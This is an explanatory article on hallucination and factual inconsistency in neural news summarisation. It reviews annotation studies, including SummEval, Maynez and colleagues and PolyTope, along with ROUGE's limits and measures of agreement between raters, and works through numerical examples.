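# Hallucination and factual inconsistency in neural summarisation: the evidence from annotation studies

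## What a faithful summary is and how people judge one

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to shorten a document while keeping its main points. Most summarisation programs today are neural networks, which learn from large collections of text. They write fluent prose, but they sometimes state things that the document does not support, such as a wrong name or an invented date. These errors read much like correct statements, so the most direct way to find them is to compare the summary with its source. Research groups have paid people to do this for thousands of summaries, mostly of news articles.

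An *extractive* summariser copies sentences from the source, and an *abstractive* one writes new sentences. Copying is less likely to introduce errors. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency* (Cao, 2021) describes extractive summaries as mostly true to the source because every sentence comes from it. They can still mislead if, for example, a copied "he" ends up next to the wrong name. But an abstractive summary can paraphrase and combine sentences, and it can be shorter than any sentence in the document.

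Early abstractive systems could write sentences that weren't in the source, and this freedom led to factual errors. In *Get To The Point*, See, Liu and Manning (2017) describe a CNN article in which Nigeria's newly elected president, Muhammadu Buhari, promised to thwart criminals who contribute to the country's instability. A standard neural model of the time wrote that his administration was confident it could "destabilize nigeria's economy".

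### Where the example summaries come from

Training a summariser of this kind takes hundreds of thousands of examples, far more than anyone would pay people to write, so researchers collected text that news sites had already published with their articles. The *reference summary* is the human-written text paired with an article in a dataset and treated as the correct summary.

Two datasets dominate the annotation studies. In *CNN/Daily Mail*, the reference summaries are the bullet-point highlights that accompany each article, joined into a paragraph. The version See and colleagues used has 287,226 training pairs. Its articles average 781 words (counting punctuation marks) and its references average 56 words, or a little under four sentences. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) introduced the other dataset, *XSum* (short for "extreme summarisation"), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*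 They built it from 226,711 BBC articles, removing each article's introductory sentence and using it as the reference summary for the rest.

XSum references average 23 words, and Narayan and colleagues found that 36% of the words in them do not occur in the article, compared with 17% in CNN/Daily Mail. They wanted a task that copying could not solve. But each reference is the article's own opening sentence, and journalists expect people to read that sentence with the rest of the article, so they may give a full name or a date only there. Removing the sentence from the article to use as the reference also removes the only support for those details.

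News articles also put the important material first. In *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues asked people to pick out the most important sentences in 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles, and nearly 60% of the important material was in the first third of the text. A very crude method called *Lead-3*, which takes an article's first three sentences as its summary, therefore works surprisingly well. It involves no learning and adds nothing that isn't in the article, and researchers use it as the baseline that a real system should beat.

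### What training rewards

An abstractive model writes one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model to make the word in the reference summary more probable. See and colleagues define the loss at step *t* as −log P(w\*), where w\* is the reference's word at that step, and the loss for a whole summary as the average over its words. The loss at a step is 0.69 if the model gives w\* a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives w\* a probability of 0.01.

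During training, the article serves only as the model's input. No term in the loss compares the summary with the article, so a reference word counts the same whether or not the article supports it.

This matters more because unsupported words are not rare in the references. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) compared 300 headlines from Gigaword, a news dataset, with the text a model would see, and judged that 35% required facts absent from that text. One headline said Microsoft was making a software upgrade available on "Thursday", but the text didn't mention a day. They argue that a model that learns to give "Thursday" a high probability there must also put invented dates into other headlines. Training can't ignore such cases either, because the loss on a word grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. Headlines with unsupported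 facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest, so about a third of the headlines accounted for nearly half of the total loss.

King, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Say What You Don't Know*, use a case from XSum to show why a model guesses. The reference summary reported that the football club Cheltenham Town had signed the Hibernian striker Brian Graham on a free transfer. The article did not give Graham's first name or position, or mention that the transfer was free. BART, a widely used summariser at the time, generated a summary in which the club signed "midfielder Scott Graham" on loan.

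King and colleagues explain such hallucinations by comparing probabilities. In a sample of 43 references about player signings, 88% named the player's position. A summary that omits the position therefore has a probability of about 12%, and any guess with a higher probability scores better than an omission. Football has few positions, so "midfielder" easily exceeds 12%, even when it is more likely to be wrong than right. The argument makes a simplifying assumption about how the probabilities combine, and they accept that hallucination is probably more complicated. They did find, however, that BART's summaries overused the positions that were most common in the training data.

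### Faithful, factual, and two kinds of hallucination

A summary is *faithful* if the source document supports it, and *factual* if it is true in the world, whether or not the document says so. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that a model's output can be true without support from its evidence, and that output faithful to a misleading source can be false.

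A *hallucination* is a span of a summary that the source does not support. The standard division of hallucinations into two types comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents material in the source, and an *extrinsic* hallucination adds material not found there. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the source do not count as hallucinations.

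Their main example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative member of parliament who had just won his party's vote to choose a candidate for mayor of London. The article mentions Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. Several systems summarised it:

- One began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan has been chosen as the candidate". Khan, London and the office of mayor are all in the article, but the article does not say that Khan had held the office. "Former London mayor" is an intrinsic hallucination. It was also false. The German broadcaster DW's *Housing crisis tops London's mayoral race* (2015) describes Khan as a former human rights lawyer who had served in Gordon Brown's government.
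- Another announced that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor. The name "Nigel" occurs nowhere in the article, so it is an extrinsic hallucination, and a false one.
- A third referred to "the 2016 London mayoral election". The article does not give the year, which makes "2016" extrinsic as well, but it is true. The journalist's own reference summary contains the same hallucination.

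The third system's sentence also named the candidate as "Zac Goldwin" and had him seeking the Labour nomination, so it was not factual despite one correct guess. A fourth system produced "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election", which is entirely faithful.

Intrinsic hallucinations can be true, so the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations does not neatly separate false ones from possibly harmless ones. Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President of the United States without connecting them. A summary of that article that says "President Obama" contains a true intrinsic hallucination.

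Maynez and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on whether a true hallucination is a fault. They would accept one if it makes the summary better, since human writers also draw on background knowledge. The answer depends largely on how the summary is used. Adding a correct year, such as "2016", does no harm to a reader who wants the news, but any addition, true or false, misleads a reader who needs to know what a particular document says.

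The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have also shifted since 2020. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "intrinsic" only for text that directly contradicts the input, and its definition of "extrinsic" includes consistency with the model's training data. In HalluLens, a recent set of tests for language models, "intrinsic" covers anything that the material supplied to the model does not support, and "extrinsic" refers only to what the model should have learned in training. Under the HalluLens definition, "Nigel" and "2016" would both be intrinsic. Rates of "extrinsic hallucination" from 2020 and 2026 may therefore not measure the same thing.

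*Entailment* is a stricter form of support, in which the truth of one text guarantees the truth of another. If an article entails a summary, the summary is faithful. Many automatic checkers estimate whether this relation holds.

### ROUGE, and why it does not settle the matter

Reading summaries against sources is slow, so for most purposes researchers have relied on an automatic score. In 2004 Lin, in *ROUGE*, set out a family of measures that count the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. The basic version is

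ROUGE-N is the fraction of N-word sequences in the reference that also occur in the summary.

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with the reference, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Later papers usually report an average of the share of the reference's words that occur in the summary and the share of the summary's words that occur in the reference, so that a system cannot score well just by writing long summaries.

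Lin's own example shows the weakness. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, the summaries "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, because each shares one word pair with the reference ("the gunman"). If the second summary is changed to the past tense, "the gunman killed police", its ROUGE-1 score is 100%, although it reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L does better here and gives it 50%.

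Real summaries show a similar pattern. The sentence about Nigel Goldsmith scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, while the best system averaged 38.4 across the 500 articles in Maynez and colleagues' sample. Kryściński and colleagues compared ROUGE with human ratings of faithfulness for 13 systems on 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles and found a correlation of at most 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

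Lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of an article, is hard to beat on CNN/Daily Mail when summaries are scored with ROUGE. It scored 40.3 on ROUGE-1 in the tests by See and colleagues, whose best model reached 39.5. The equivalent baseline on XSum copies the first sentence left after the reference summary is removed from the article, and it scores only 16.3.

### How an annotation study works

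In an annotation study, researchers draw articles at random from the part of a dataset that the systems did not train on, then run each system on every article. Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles and collected four machine-written summaries and the reference summary for each, 2,500 in all. Sample size limits how precisely a study can estimate the rate of unfaithful summaries. If 30 of 100 randomly chosen summaries are unfaithful, the true rate could easily be nine percentage points higher or lower. With 500 summaries, the margin shrinks to about four points.

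Raters need instructions on whether background knowledge counts as support and how much inference to allow. They also have to judge faithfulness separately from other qualities. A summary can be entirely faithful but lack *coherence* (its sentences do not form a connected text), contain *redundancy* (repeated or unnecessary content), or omit the main point. Maynez and colleagues trained their raters, ran two pilot rounds on articles that they did not use again, and told the raters to ignore the general quality of the summary. To find out which hallucinations were true, they ran a separate round in which raters could consult Wikipedia and Google Search.

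Researchers must also choose whether raters judge spans of words, sentences or whole summaries. Marking spans takes longest but shows where the error is. To judge a whole summary from its spans or sentences, most researchers apply the *conjunctive rule*, under which a summary is faithful only if every part of it is. Longer summaries are therefore less likely to pass. If each sentence independently has a 90% chance of being faithful, a three-sentence summary has a 73% chance.

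The scale matters as much as the unit. A yes/no question gives a rate directly, whereas a scale from 1 to 5 gives an average that needs interpreting. When King and colleagues had people rate the faithfulness of BART's XSum summaries on such a scale, the average was 3.9. 71% of the summaries scored 4 or 5, but only 29% scored 5, so the same ratings can be used to say that most of the summaries were acceptable or that most contained some fault.

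Several people usually judge each summary, so researchers have to combine their judgements. Kryściński and colleagues averaged the scores of five judges. Maynez and colleagues counted a word as hallucinated only if all three raters had marked it. If each of three raters independently notices a given error 80% of the time, all three will catch it in 51% of cases, at least two in 90%, and at least one in 99%. Requiring a unanimous vote therefore keeps out false alarms but misses many real errors.

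### Measuring agreement between raters

Researchers still use the labels from these studies after the systems that wrote the summaries have fallen out of use. They test automatic checkers against the labels, including any *LLM judge*, a large language model asked to decide whether a summary is faithful. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a new language model, includes a yes/no test on 1,250 summaries with the labels that Maynez and colleagues collected in 2020. If the raters were inconsistent, results measured against their labels are less reliable.

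The usual check is *inter-annotator agreement*, or how far independent raters give the same label. Raw agreement is a poor guide, because two people who say "faithful" nearly every time will agree nearly every time, even if neither reads the article. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the formula

κ = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe),

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement to expect by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

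Suppose two raters label 100 summaries. Both say "faithful" for 80 and both say "unfaithful" for 8. They disagree about the other 12, with each rater saying "faithful" for 6 of them. Raw agreement is 88%. Each rater says "faithful" 86 times and "unfaithful" 14 times. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would both have said "faithful" in 0.86 × 0.86, or about 74%, of cases, and both "unfaithful" in 0.14 × 0.14, or about 2%. Chance agreement is therefore about 76%, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.76) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 0.50.

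Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and ordered scales. Many researchers interpret the result using Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". These labels are conventional, and *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses them, calls the categories arbitrary.

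Kappa also depends on how common the errors are. If the two raters had agreed on 44 faithful and 44 unfaithful summaries and split on the remaining 12 as before, raw agreement would still be 88%, but kappa would be 0.76. The lower kappa in the first case reflects a real difficulty in identifying unfaithful summaries, since the raters agreed on only 8 of the 20 that at least one of them called unfaithful. Across all 100 summaries, the error rate is 8% if both raters must call a summary unfaithful and 20% if one is enough.

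## Ratings of CNN/Daily Mail summaries by crowd workers and experts

In 2019 Kryściński and colleagues at the software company Salesforce examined how researchers trained and tested summarisers on CNN/Daily Mail. Their study found the near-zero correlation between ROUGE and human ratings. Several of them then worked with researchers at Yale University to collect new ratings, this time from experts as well as crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online). *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) found almost no correlation between the two groups' scores, which casts doubt on the crowd ratings in the first study.

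### Early counts of unfaithful summaries

Besides collecting ratings, Kryściński and colleagues read 200 summaries themselves. They drew articles at random, took a summary of each from a randomly chosen abstractive system, and looked only for factual errors. They found errors in 60 of the 200 (30%). One article was about Brady Olson, a teacher who tackled a student after the student opened fire at a school. The summary said that Olson had opened fire. The researchers thought readers could explain away some of the errors, but that many were serious.

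A sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about six percentage points. It is harder to say how much the count depends on the readers' judgement, since the study gives no measure of agreement for it.

Two earlier studies found similar figures. In *Faithful to the Original*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017) worked with Gigaword, where the task is to turn one sentence of about 30 words into a headline of about eight. They checked 100 headlines from a standard neural system and judged 68 faithful and 27 unfaithful. The other five were too incomplete to judge. In one source sentence, officials had postponed the repatriation of Bosnian Muslims, and the system wrote "bosnian moslems postponed". They noticed that the system tended to take the words nearest the verb as the verb's subject and object. When they also gave a system short statements of who did what, extracted from the sentence, only 6 of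 100 headlines were unfaithful.

In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers judge each sentence of CNN/Daily Mail summaries, and counted a summary as correct only if every sentence was. The model by See and colleagues produced 8 incorrect summaries out of 100, while two newer systems produced 25 and 26. One incorrect sentence read "prince george is due to give birth to her second child". Falke and colleagues suspected that the newer systems made more errors because they rewrote more of the source text. Summary length did not seem to explain the difference. The system with the fewest errors had the lowest ROUGE scores of the three.

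| Study | Task | Summaries judged | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Headline for one sentence | 100 from one system | 27% |
| Falke and colleagues | CNN/Daily Mail summary | 100 from each of three systems | 8%, 25%, 26% |
| Kryściński and colleagues | CNN/Daily Mail summary | 200 from randomly chosen systems | 30% |

Later papers often quote these numbers without the details. Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, write that up to 30% of summaries from abstractive systems contain hallucinated facts, and cite the headline study, which tested one system on much shorter texts. They also repeat the 25% from Falke and colleagues as a rate for recent systems in general, although the average over the three systems was 20% and the best had a rate of 8%. Fabbri and colleagues likewise describe the 2019 result as "up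 to 30%", but 30% was the overall rate for a mixture of systems, so some probably did worse. The similarity of the three figures (27%, 25% and 30%) is partly a coincidence, and none of them is a general error rate for abstractive summarisation.

### Flaws in the reference summaries

Kryściński and colleagues also used simple pattern matching to search the reference summaries for text that plainly did not belong. They found links to other articles, placeholder text and leftover web-page code in 4.19% of the test set, compared with 0.47% of the training set. For example, the reference for an article on the footballer Michael Carrick ended with an invitation to read a different story, about a Christmas party. The true share of flawed references is probably higher, because pattern matching can't detect a fluent sentence whose content is missing from the article.

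Even a clean reference is only one of many reasonable summaries. To find out how much people agree on what matters, Kryściński and colleagues had five people summarise each of 100 articles, which averaged 16.6 sentences, and highlight the sentences they used. In a second version of the task, the summary had to answer three questions written by other workers. For an article about an auction of the letters that once hung over Yankee Stadium, one question was who owned them.

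| People who had to choose a sentence | Sentences per article, no questions | Sentences per article, three questions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 5.41 | 4.52 |
| At least 2 | 1.70 | 2.40 |
| At least 3 | 0.63 | 1.39 |
| At least 4 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| All 5 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Without questions, a majority of the five annotators agreed on fewer than one sentence per article, and all five agreed on only about three sentences across all 100 articles. The questions more than doubled majority agreement, but it was still low.

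These figures somewhat overstate the disagreement. News articles repeat information, so two people can highlight different sentences for the same fact. Kryściński and colleagues also noted that the writers identified the main topic. Still, a system that picks details other than those in the reference will lose ROUGE points, even if many readers would have picked the same details as the system.

### How SummEval collected its ratings

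Fabbri and colleagues randomly chose 100 articles from the CNN/Daily Mail test set and collected summaries of them from 16 neural systems published between 2017 and 2019. Five crowd workers and three experts rated every summary. The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and each had at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97% or more. Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarisation, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis on it.

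Both groups worked from the same instructions. They read the article, saw its summaries in small groups that always included the reference, and gave each summary a score from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- **Relevance:** whether the summary contains all the important points and only those.
- **Consistency:** whether the facts in the summary agree with those in the article. Raters had to consider whether it reproduced "all facts accurately" and did not make up untrue information.
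- **Fluency:** whether the individual sentences are well written and grammatical.
- **Coherence:** whether the sentences fit together and sound natural as a whole.

"Consistency" here is meant to mean faithfulness, and elsewhere in the paper Fabbri and colleagues define it strictly, as containing only statements that the source entails. The definition given to raters is looser. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, use it as an example of how small differences in wording can lead to different judgements of the same summary, particularly one that is factual but not faithful. A rater looking for "untrue" information might accept a correct date that the article never gives. Another might take "all facts" as a reason to mark down a summary for leaving something out.

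Relevance also combines several faults. A low score can mean that the summary missed the main point, included trivia or repeated itself. A different study, of ten systems on the same dataset, counted each of these faults separately.

### What the experts thought of the summaries

The table gives the average expert scores for a selection of the systems, with the faithfulness column taken from the "consistency" ratings.

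| Summaries | Coherence | Faithfulness | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |
| Lead-3 | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| Pointer-generator (See and colleagues) | 3.29 | 4.65 | 4.79 | 3.55 |
| Fast-abs-rl | 2.38 | 4.67 | 4.50 | 3.52 |
| Bottom-Up | 2.73 | 4.25 | 4.42 | 3.38 |
| Improve-abs | 2.28 | 3.27 | 3.65 | 3.15 |
| BART | 4.18 | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.25 |

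BART and Lead-3 both scored higher than the human-written references on all four qualities. Of the 16 neural systems, 13 scored higher than the references on faithfulness.

BART's average score of 4.94 does not convert directly into an error rate. The average is 0.06 points below the maximum of 5. If every faulty summary lost one point, 6% of BART's summaries were faulty, but if every faulty summary lost three points, only 2% were.

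Falke and colleagues tested the pointer-generator, Fast-abs-rl and Bottom-Up on a separate sample of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles, and found 8%, 26% and 25% of the summaries unfaithful, respectively. The experts in SummEval also scored Bottom-Up below the pointer-generator, but they scored Fast-abs-rl almost the same as the pointer-generator. Chance differences between the samples may account for some of this disagreement. Fast-abs-rl may also have made more errors but milder ones, which would raise the share of summaries marked unfaithful but might have little effect on an average score.

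The references scored badly largely because of extraneous text and the dataset's formatting, and the quality of the journalists' writing had little to do with it. Fabbri and colleagues found that many references contained links and teasers for other stories. Nothing in the article supported this text, so the experts treated it as hallucination and lowered the scores for faithfulness and relevance. One reference, about the footballer Radamel Falcao, ended with an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news, and got 2.0 for faithfulness. Coherence suffered because the dataset joins separate bullet points, which do not need to follow on from one another, into a paragraph.

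In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained summarisers on people's preferences at OpenAI. Their raters also scored Lead-3 above the references for overall quality on CNN/Daily Mail, with averages of 6.23 and 5.54 out of 7. Lead-3 summaries are about 50% longer and so cover more, but Lead-3 still scored slightly higher after an adjustment for length, at an estimated 5.68. The raters were even told to put less weight on how smoothly the sentences flowed, because the references had started as bullet points.

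This result surprised Stiennon and colleagues, so they checked the 20 of 143 cases in which raters had preferred Lead-3 by three points or more. In 13 of them, the reference summary left out a key point, often because the highlights are written for readers who have seen the headline, which the dataset does not include. In ten, the reference added information not in the article. These ten alone are 7% of the 143 cases, already more than the 4.19% found by pattern matching.

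A system trained on CNN/Daily Mail that matched the references perfectly would write summaries that people like less than the first three sentences of the article. "Better than the human reference" is therefore a low bar on this dataset, which is one reason later studies hired writers to produce new summaries.

### Crowd workers against experts

Fabbri and colleagues averaged each summary's scores separately for crowd workers and experts. The correlation between the two sets of averages was close to 0.

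The problem can be seen in three summaries of an article about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover while a tourist, David Meadwell, filmed him.

| Summary | Experts: faithfulness | Crowd: faithfulness | Experts: fluency | Crowd: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Reads as if Meadwell had slipped | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
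| Accurate, but repeats words ("camera camera camera") | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The crowd workers gave their lowest faithfulness score to the third summary, which was clumsy but accurate, and a higher one to the summary that was wrong. They seem to have noticed a problem and lowered all the scores a little. Fabbri and colleagues saw the same tendency in the full data, where the crowd workers' ratings were similar across all four qualities, and suggested that a general impression of the summary had influenced each score.

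The crowd workers agreed with one another to some extent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49. But raters can agree while all responding to the wrong thing, such as awkward phrasing when the question is about facts.

Later studies have had similar trouble with crowd workers. *LongEval* (2023), a study of long summaries, tested whether people could detect errors planted in summaries. Mechanical Turk workers answered a yes/no question correctly 62% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15, while freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers passed the attention checks. Experts reviewed a sample of the spans that workers had marked as errors and found no error in slightly over half.

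Crowd work can succeed if the task is narrow enough. Falke and colleagues asked workers whether a single sentence was correct given the article, and highlighted the source sentence that shared the most words with it. They combined nine answers per sentence with a statistical model that gave more weight to reliable workers. The combined labels agreed well with those of two annotators from their lab (a kappa of 0.74 on 140 sentences). Agreement was much lower with one worker per sentence. A yes/no question about one sentence leaves less room for a general impression than four scores for a whole summary.

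Training helps too. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room for questions. When choosing the better of two summaries, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes an entrance test in which crowd workers rate several summaries of each of 20 source documents. Experts have already rated the same summaries, and only workers whose scores correlate with the experts' at 0.65 or more on every quality may continue. This screens out careless workers, but it also selects people who judge summaries as the experts do, so later agreement between the two groups is not independent evidence that the experts are right.

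Researchers keep trying crowd workers because they are fast. Dai and colleagues cite a project that collected 7,000 crowd annotations in one day, and then needed about ten days to get 4,200 from three students. They also question who should count as an expert. Most "experts" in these studies are researchers in summarisation or language processing, who may care about different errors from the people who write and read summaries. This seems to matter less for faithfulness than for relevance, because whether a summary matches its source does not depend on the reader's interests.

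### Expert agreement before and after discussion

In the first round of rating, the experts agreed with each other less than the crowd workers did, with an alpha of 0.41. Fabbri and colleagues considered agreement too low in both groups.

The experts therefore did a second round. If one expert's score was more than two points from another's, and the other two experts were within a point of each other, the outlier checked the summary again. For any other gap that large, all three checked it again. The experts could see one another's first-round scores and discussed contested cases where necessary. Alpha was 0.71 after this round, and the experts still disagreed most about relevance and coherence.

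The alpha of 0.41 comes from experts working independently, so it gives some idea of how well a new expert with the same instructions would agree with these three. The alpha of 0.71 shows how far the three had resolved their disagreements. If they score a summary 5, 5 and 2, and the third expert changes the 2 to a 5, alpha rises whether that expert had misread the summary or had spotted an error that the others missed.

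The second possibility is a concern for faithfulness because factual errors can be easy to overlook. If each expert independently has a 30% chance of noticing a particular error, exactly one of the three will notice it in 44% of cases, and two or more in only 22%. Under the procedure, only the lone expert is asked to reconsider. Fabbri and colleagues recognised that this might pull scores towards the first-round average, and encouraged the experts to stay critical.

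The experts probably corrected many slips when they reviewed their first-round scores, and their final scores for the palace guard summaries are clearly more sensible than the crowd's. But the rise in alpha doesn't show that the scores improved, and the figure of 0.71 isn't comparable with agreement figures from studies in which raters never saw each other's answers.

Other researchers have copied the method. For summaries of product opinions, *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) reports that average agreement among three raters rose from 0.70 to 0.86 after a second round. The raters had discussed every pair of scores that differed by two points or more until the gap was one point or less, so agreement was almost certain to rise.

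The SummEval expert scores are also still used to evaluate automatic judges. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes tests of LLM judges on 700 of the summaries, with the average of the three experts' scores treated as the correct answer. A judge can easily do well on faithfulness by accident in these tests. One that gave every BART summary a 5 would differ from the experts by an average of only 0.06 points.

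### Why ROUGE failed in 2019 and did better in SummEval

ROUGE correlated much better with ratings of faithfulness in SummEval than in the 2019 study, although both used the same dataset and many of the same systems. The correlation was at most 0.08 in the 2019 study. In SummEval it was 0.53 for ROUGE-1, 0.59 for ROUGE-2 and 0.71 for ROUGE-3, which counts shared three-word phrases, but only 0.15 for ROUGE-L. The two studies measured different things, so the gap does not imply that either made a mistake.

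The figure of 0.08 comes from comparing individual summaries. Fabbri and colleagues made a *system-level* comparison. They averaged each system's scores over all the articles, then checked whether ROUGE and the raters ranked the systems in the same order. Averaging removes a lot of noise. Suppose a summary's ROUGE score varies by about 10 points from article to article for reasons unrelated to quality, and one system is really 2 points better than another. That difference is too small to detect in a single pair of summaries, but over 100 articles the random variation in each system's average shrinks to about 1 point, and the better system will usually have the higher average.

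The two studies also used different statistics. The 0.08 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, while SummEval used Kendall's tau, which compares rankings. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Lead-3 and the 16 neural systems make 136 pairs, so a tau of 0.59 means that the ROUGE-2 and expert rankings agreed on the order of 108 pairs and disagreed on 28.

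Kryściński and colleagues also calculated tau and got 0.27 to 0.30 for faithfulness. They appear to have ranked the systems separately for each article and averaged the results, which Dai and colleagues call a *summary-level* comparison. Their taus for the three extractive systems include 0.48, whereas a single ranking of three systems without ties can only give −1, −0.33, 0.33 or 1. Ranking the systems on one article uses only one summary per system, which makes the result much noisier than a ranking based on 100.

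The 2019 ratings also came entirely from crowd workers on Mechanical Turk, while SummEval compared ROUGE with expert ratings. If crowd ratings of faithfulness are as unreliable as the later study suggests, even a good automatic score could not have correlated well with them. The 0.08 correlation is therefore weak evidence about ROUGE itself.

However, the higher correlation in SummEval doesn't show that ROUGE can detect factual errors. Most of these systems copied heavily from the article, and in nearly all of them at least 95% of the words in the summaries also appeared in it. Kryściński and colleagues had found similar copying when they compared the output of 13 systems with Lead-3. The summaries from See and colleagues' model scored 58 on ROUGE-1 against Lead-3 and 40 against the actual references.

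Copied text is usually faithful, so among systems like these the amount of copying is a fair guide to faithfulness. Fabbri and colleagues tested this with density, the average length of the copied passage to which each word of a summary belongs. Density is calculated without using the reference summary or checking any facts, but it had a correlation of 0.65 with the experts' faithfulness scores, higher than ROUGE-2. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that heavy copying also explains why ROUGE did well with longer phrases. The correlation may not hold for systems that paraphrase.

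The ranking is also fragile. Ten of the 17 systems have average faithfulness scores between 4.90 and 4.99, so their order depends on hundredths of a point, and pairs within that group make up a third of the pairs that tau counts.

*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) repeatedly resampled the articles to estimate the uncertainty in correlations between automatic metrics and human ratings. For ROUGE-2 and the relevance ratings in SummEval, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.84, or from no correlation to a very strong one. Using the metrics to score systems on all 11,490 test articles, instead of only the 100 with human ratings, roughly halved the width of the intervals on this dataset.

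Deutsch and colleagues also point out that easy comparisons between very good and very bad systems raise a metric's system-level correlation. Researchers mostly use ROUGE to compare a new system with a slightly older one, and in the papers that Deutsch's team surveyed, the average reported gain on CNN/Daily Mail was 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. For pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart, the team found almost no correlation between the ROUGE-1 and human rankings.

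## Counting repetition, omission and factual errors in ten systems

SummEval's relevance score combines omission, unnecessary content and repetition. In *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020) counted these faults separately. They had people mark every error in ten systems' summaries of 150 randomly chosen CNN/Daily Mail articles, 1,500 summaries in all. Their method, PolyTope, adapts a framework for assessing human writing and translation. Unlike SummEval, which rated coherence, PolyTope has no category for sentences that don't fit together.

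### How PolyTope sets the severity of an error

A rater reads the article and summary side by side, selects a faulty passage, and chooses one of eight error types. The rater also chooses a *syntactic label* for the part of the sentence affected: subject, predicate (roughly, the verb), object, number or time, place or name, attribute (anything that modifies a noun), function word (such as "the" or "of") or whole sentence. A spreadsheet then looks up the error's severity.

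| Error type | Meaning | Critical in | Major in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Unneeded material from the article | Subject, predicate, object | Number or time, place or name, attribute, whole sentence |
| Omission | A key point is missing | Subject, predicate, object, number or time, whole sentence | Place or name, attribute |
| Intrinsic inaccuracy | Misrepresents the article | Subject, predicate, object, number or time, place or name | Attribute |
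| Extrinsic inaccuracy | False, and not in the article | Everything except function words | – |
| Positive-negative | Turns a positive statement negative, or the reverse | Predicate, attribute | – |
| Word order | Words in the wrong order | – | Predicate, attribute |
| Word form | Wrong tense, agreement and so on | – | – |
| Duplication | Needless repetition | – | Everything except function words |

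All other errors are minor. An addition is material from the article that doesn't belong in the summary, so it is not a hallucination. PolyTope's two kinds of inaccuracy roughly match intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, but its extrinsic type covers only false material, so it excludes correct details that the article doesn't give.

Fixed severities prevent one rater from treating a wrong date as trivial while another treats it as serious. Raters still have to decide which points are key and what is unneeded, and Kryściński and colleagues had found that people rarely agree on which sentences matter. Some severities are also debatable. For example, an unneeded subject is a critical error, but an entire unneeded sentence is only a major one.

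### From errors to a score

Each error costs a number of points that depends on its severity, and the score is

Score = (1 − total points deducted ÷ number of words) × 100.

Huang and colleagues state only that the deductions for critical, major and minor errors are in the ratio 10:5:1, but the actual values can be worked out from an example in the paper. A 72-word summary with three critical errors and one major error scored 75.69. It therefore lost 24.31% of 72, or 17.5 points, which fits deductions of 5 for a critical error and 2.5 for a major one. By the stated ratio, the deduction for a minor error should be 0.5.

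BART had 112 critical, 140 major and 2 minor errors, so it lost 560 + 350 + 1 = 911 points. Its 254 errors came to 30 per 1,000 words, which implies about 8,500 words. The score is then (1 − 911 ÷ 8,500) × 100, or about 89.3, compared with the published 89.37. The same deductions reproduce the other nine systems' scores to within 0.6 points.

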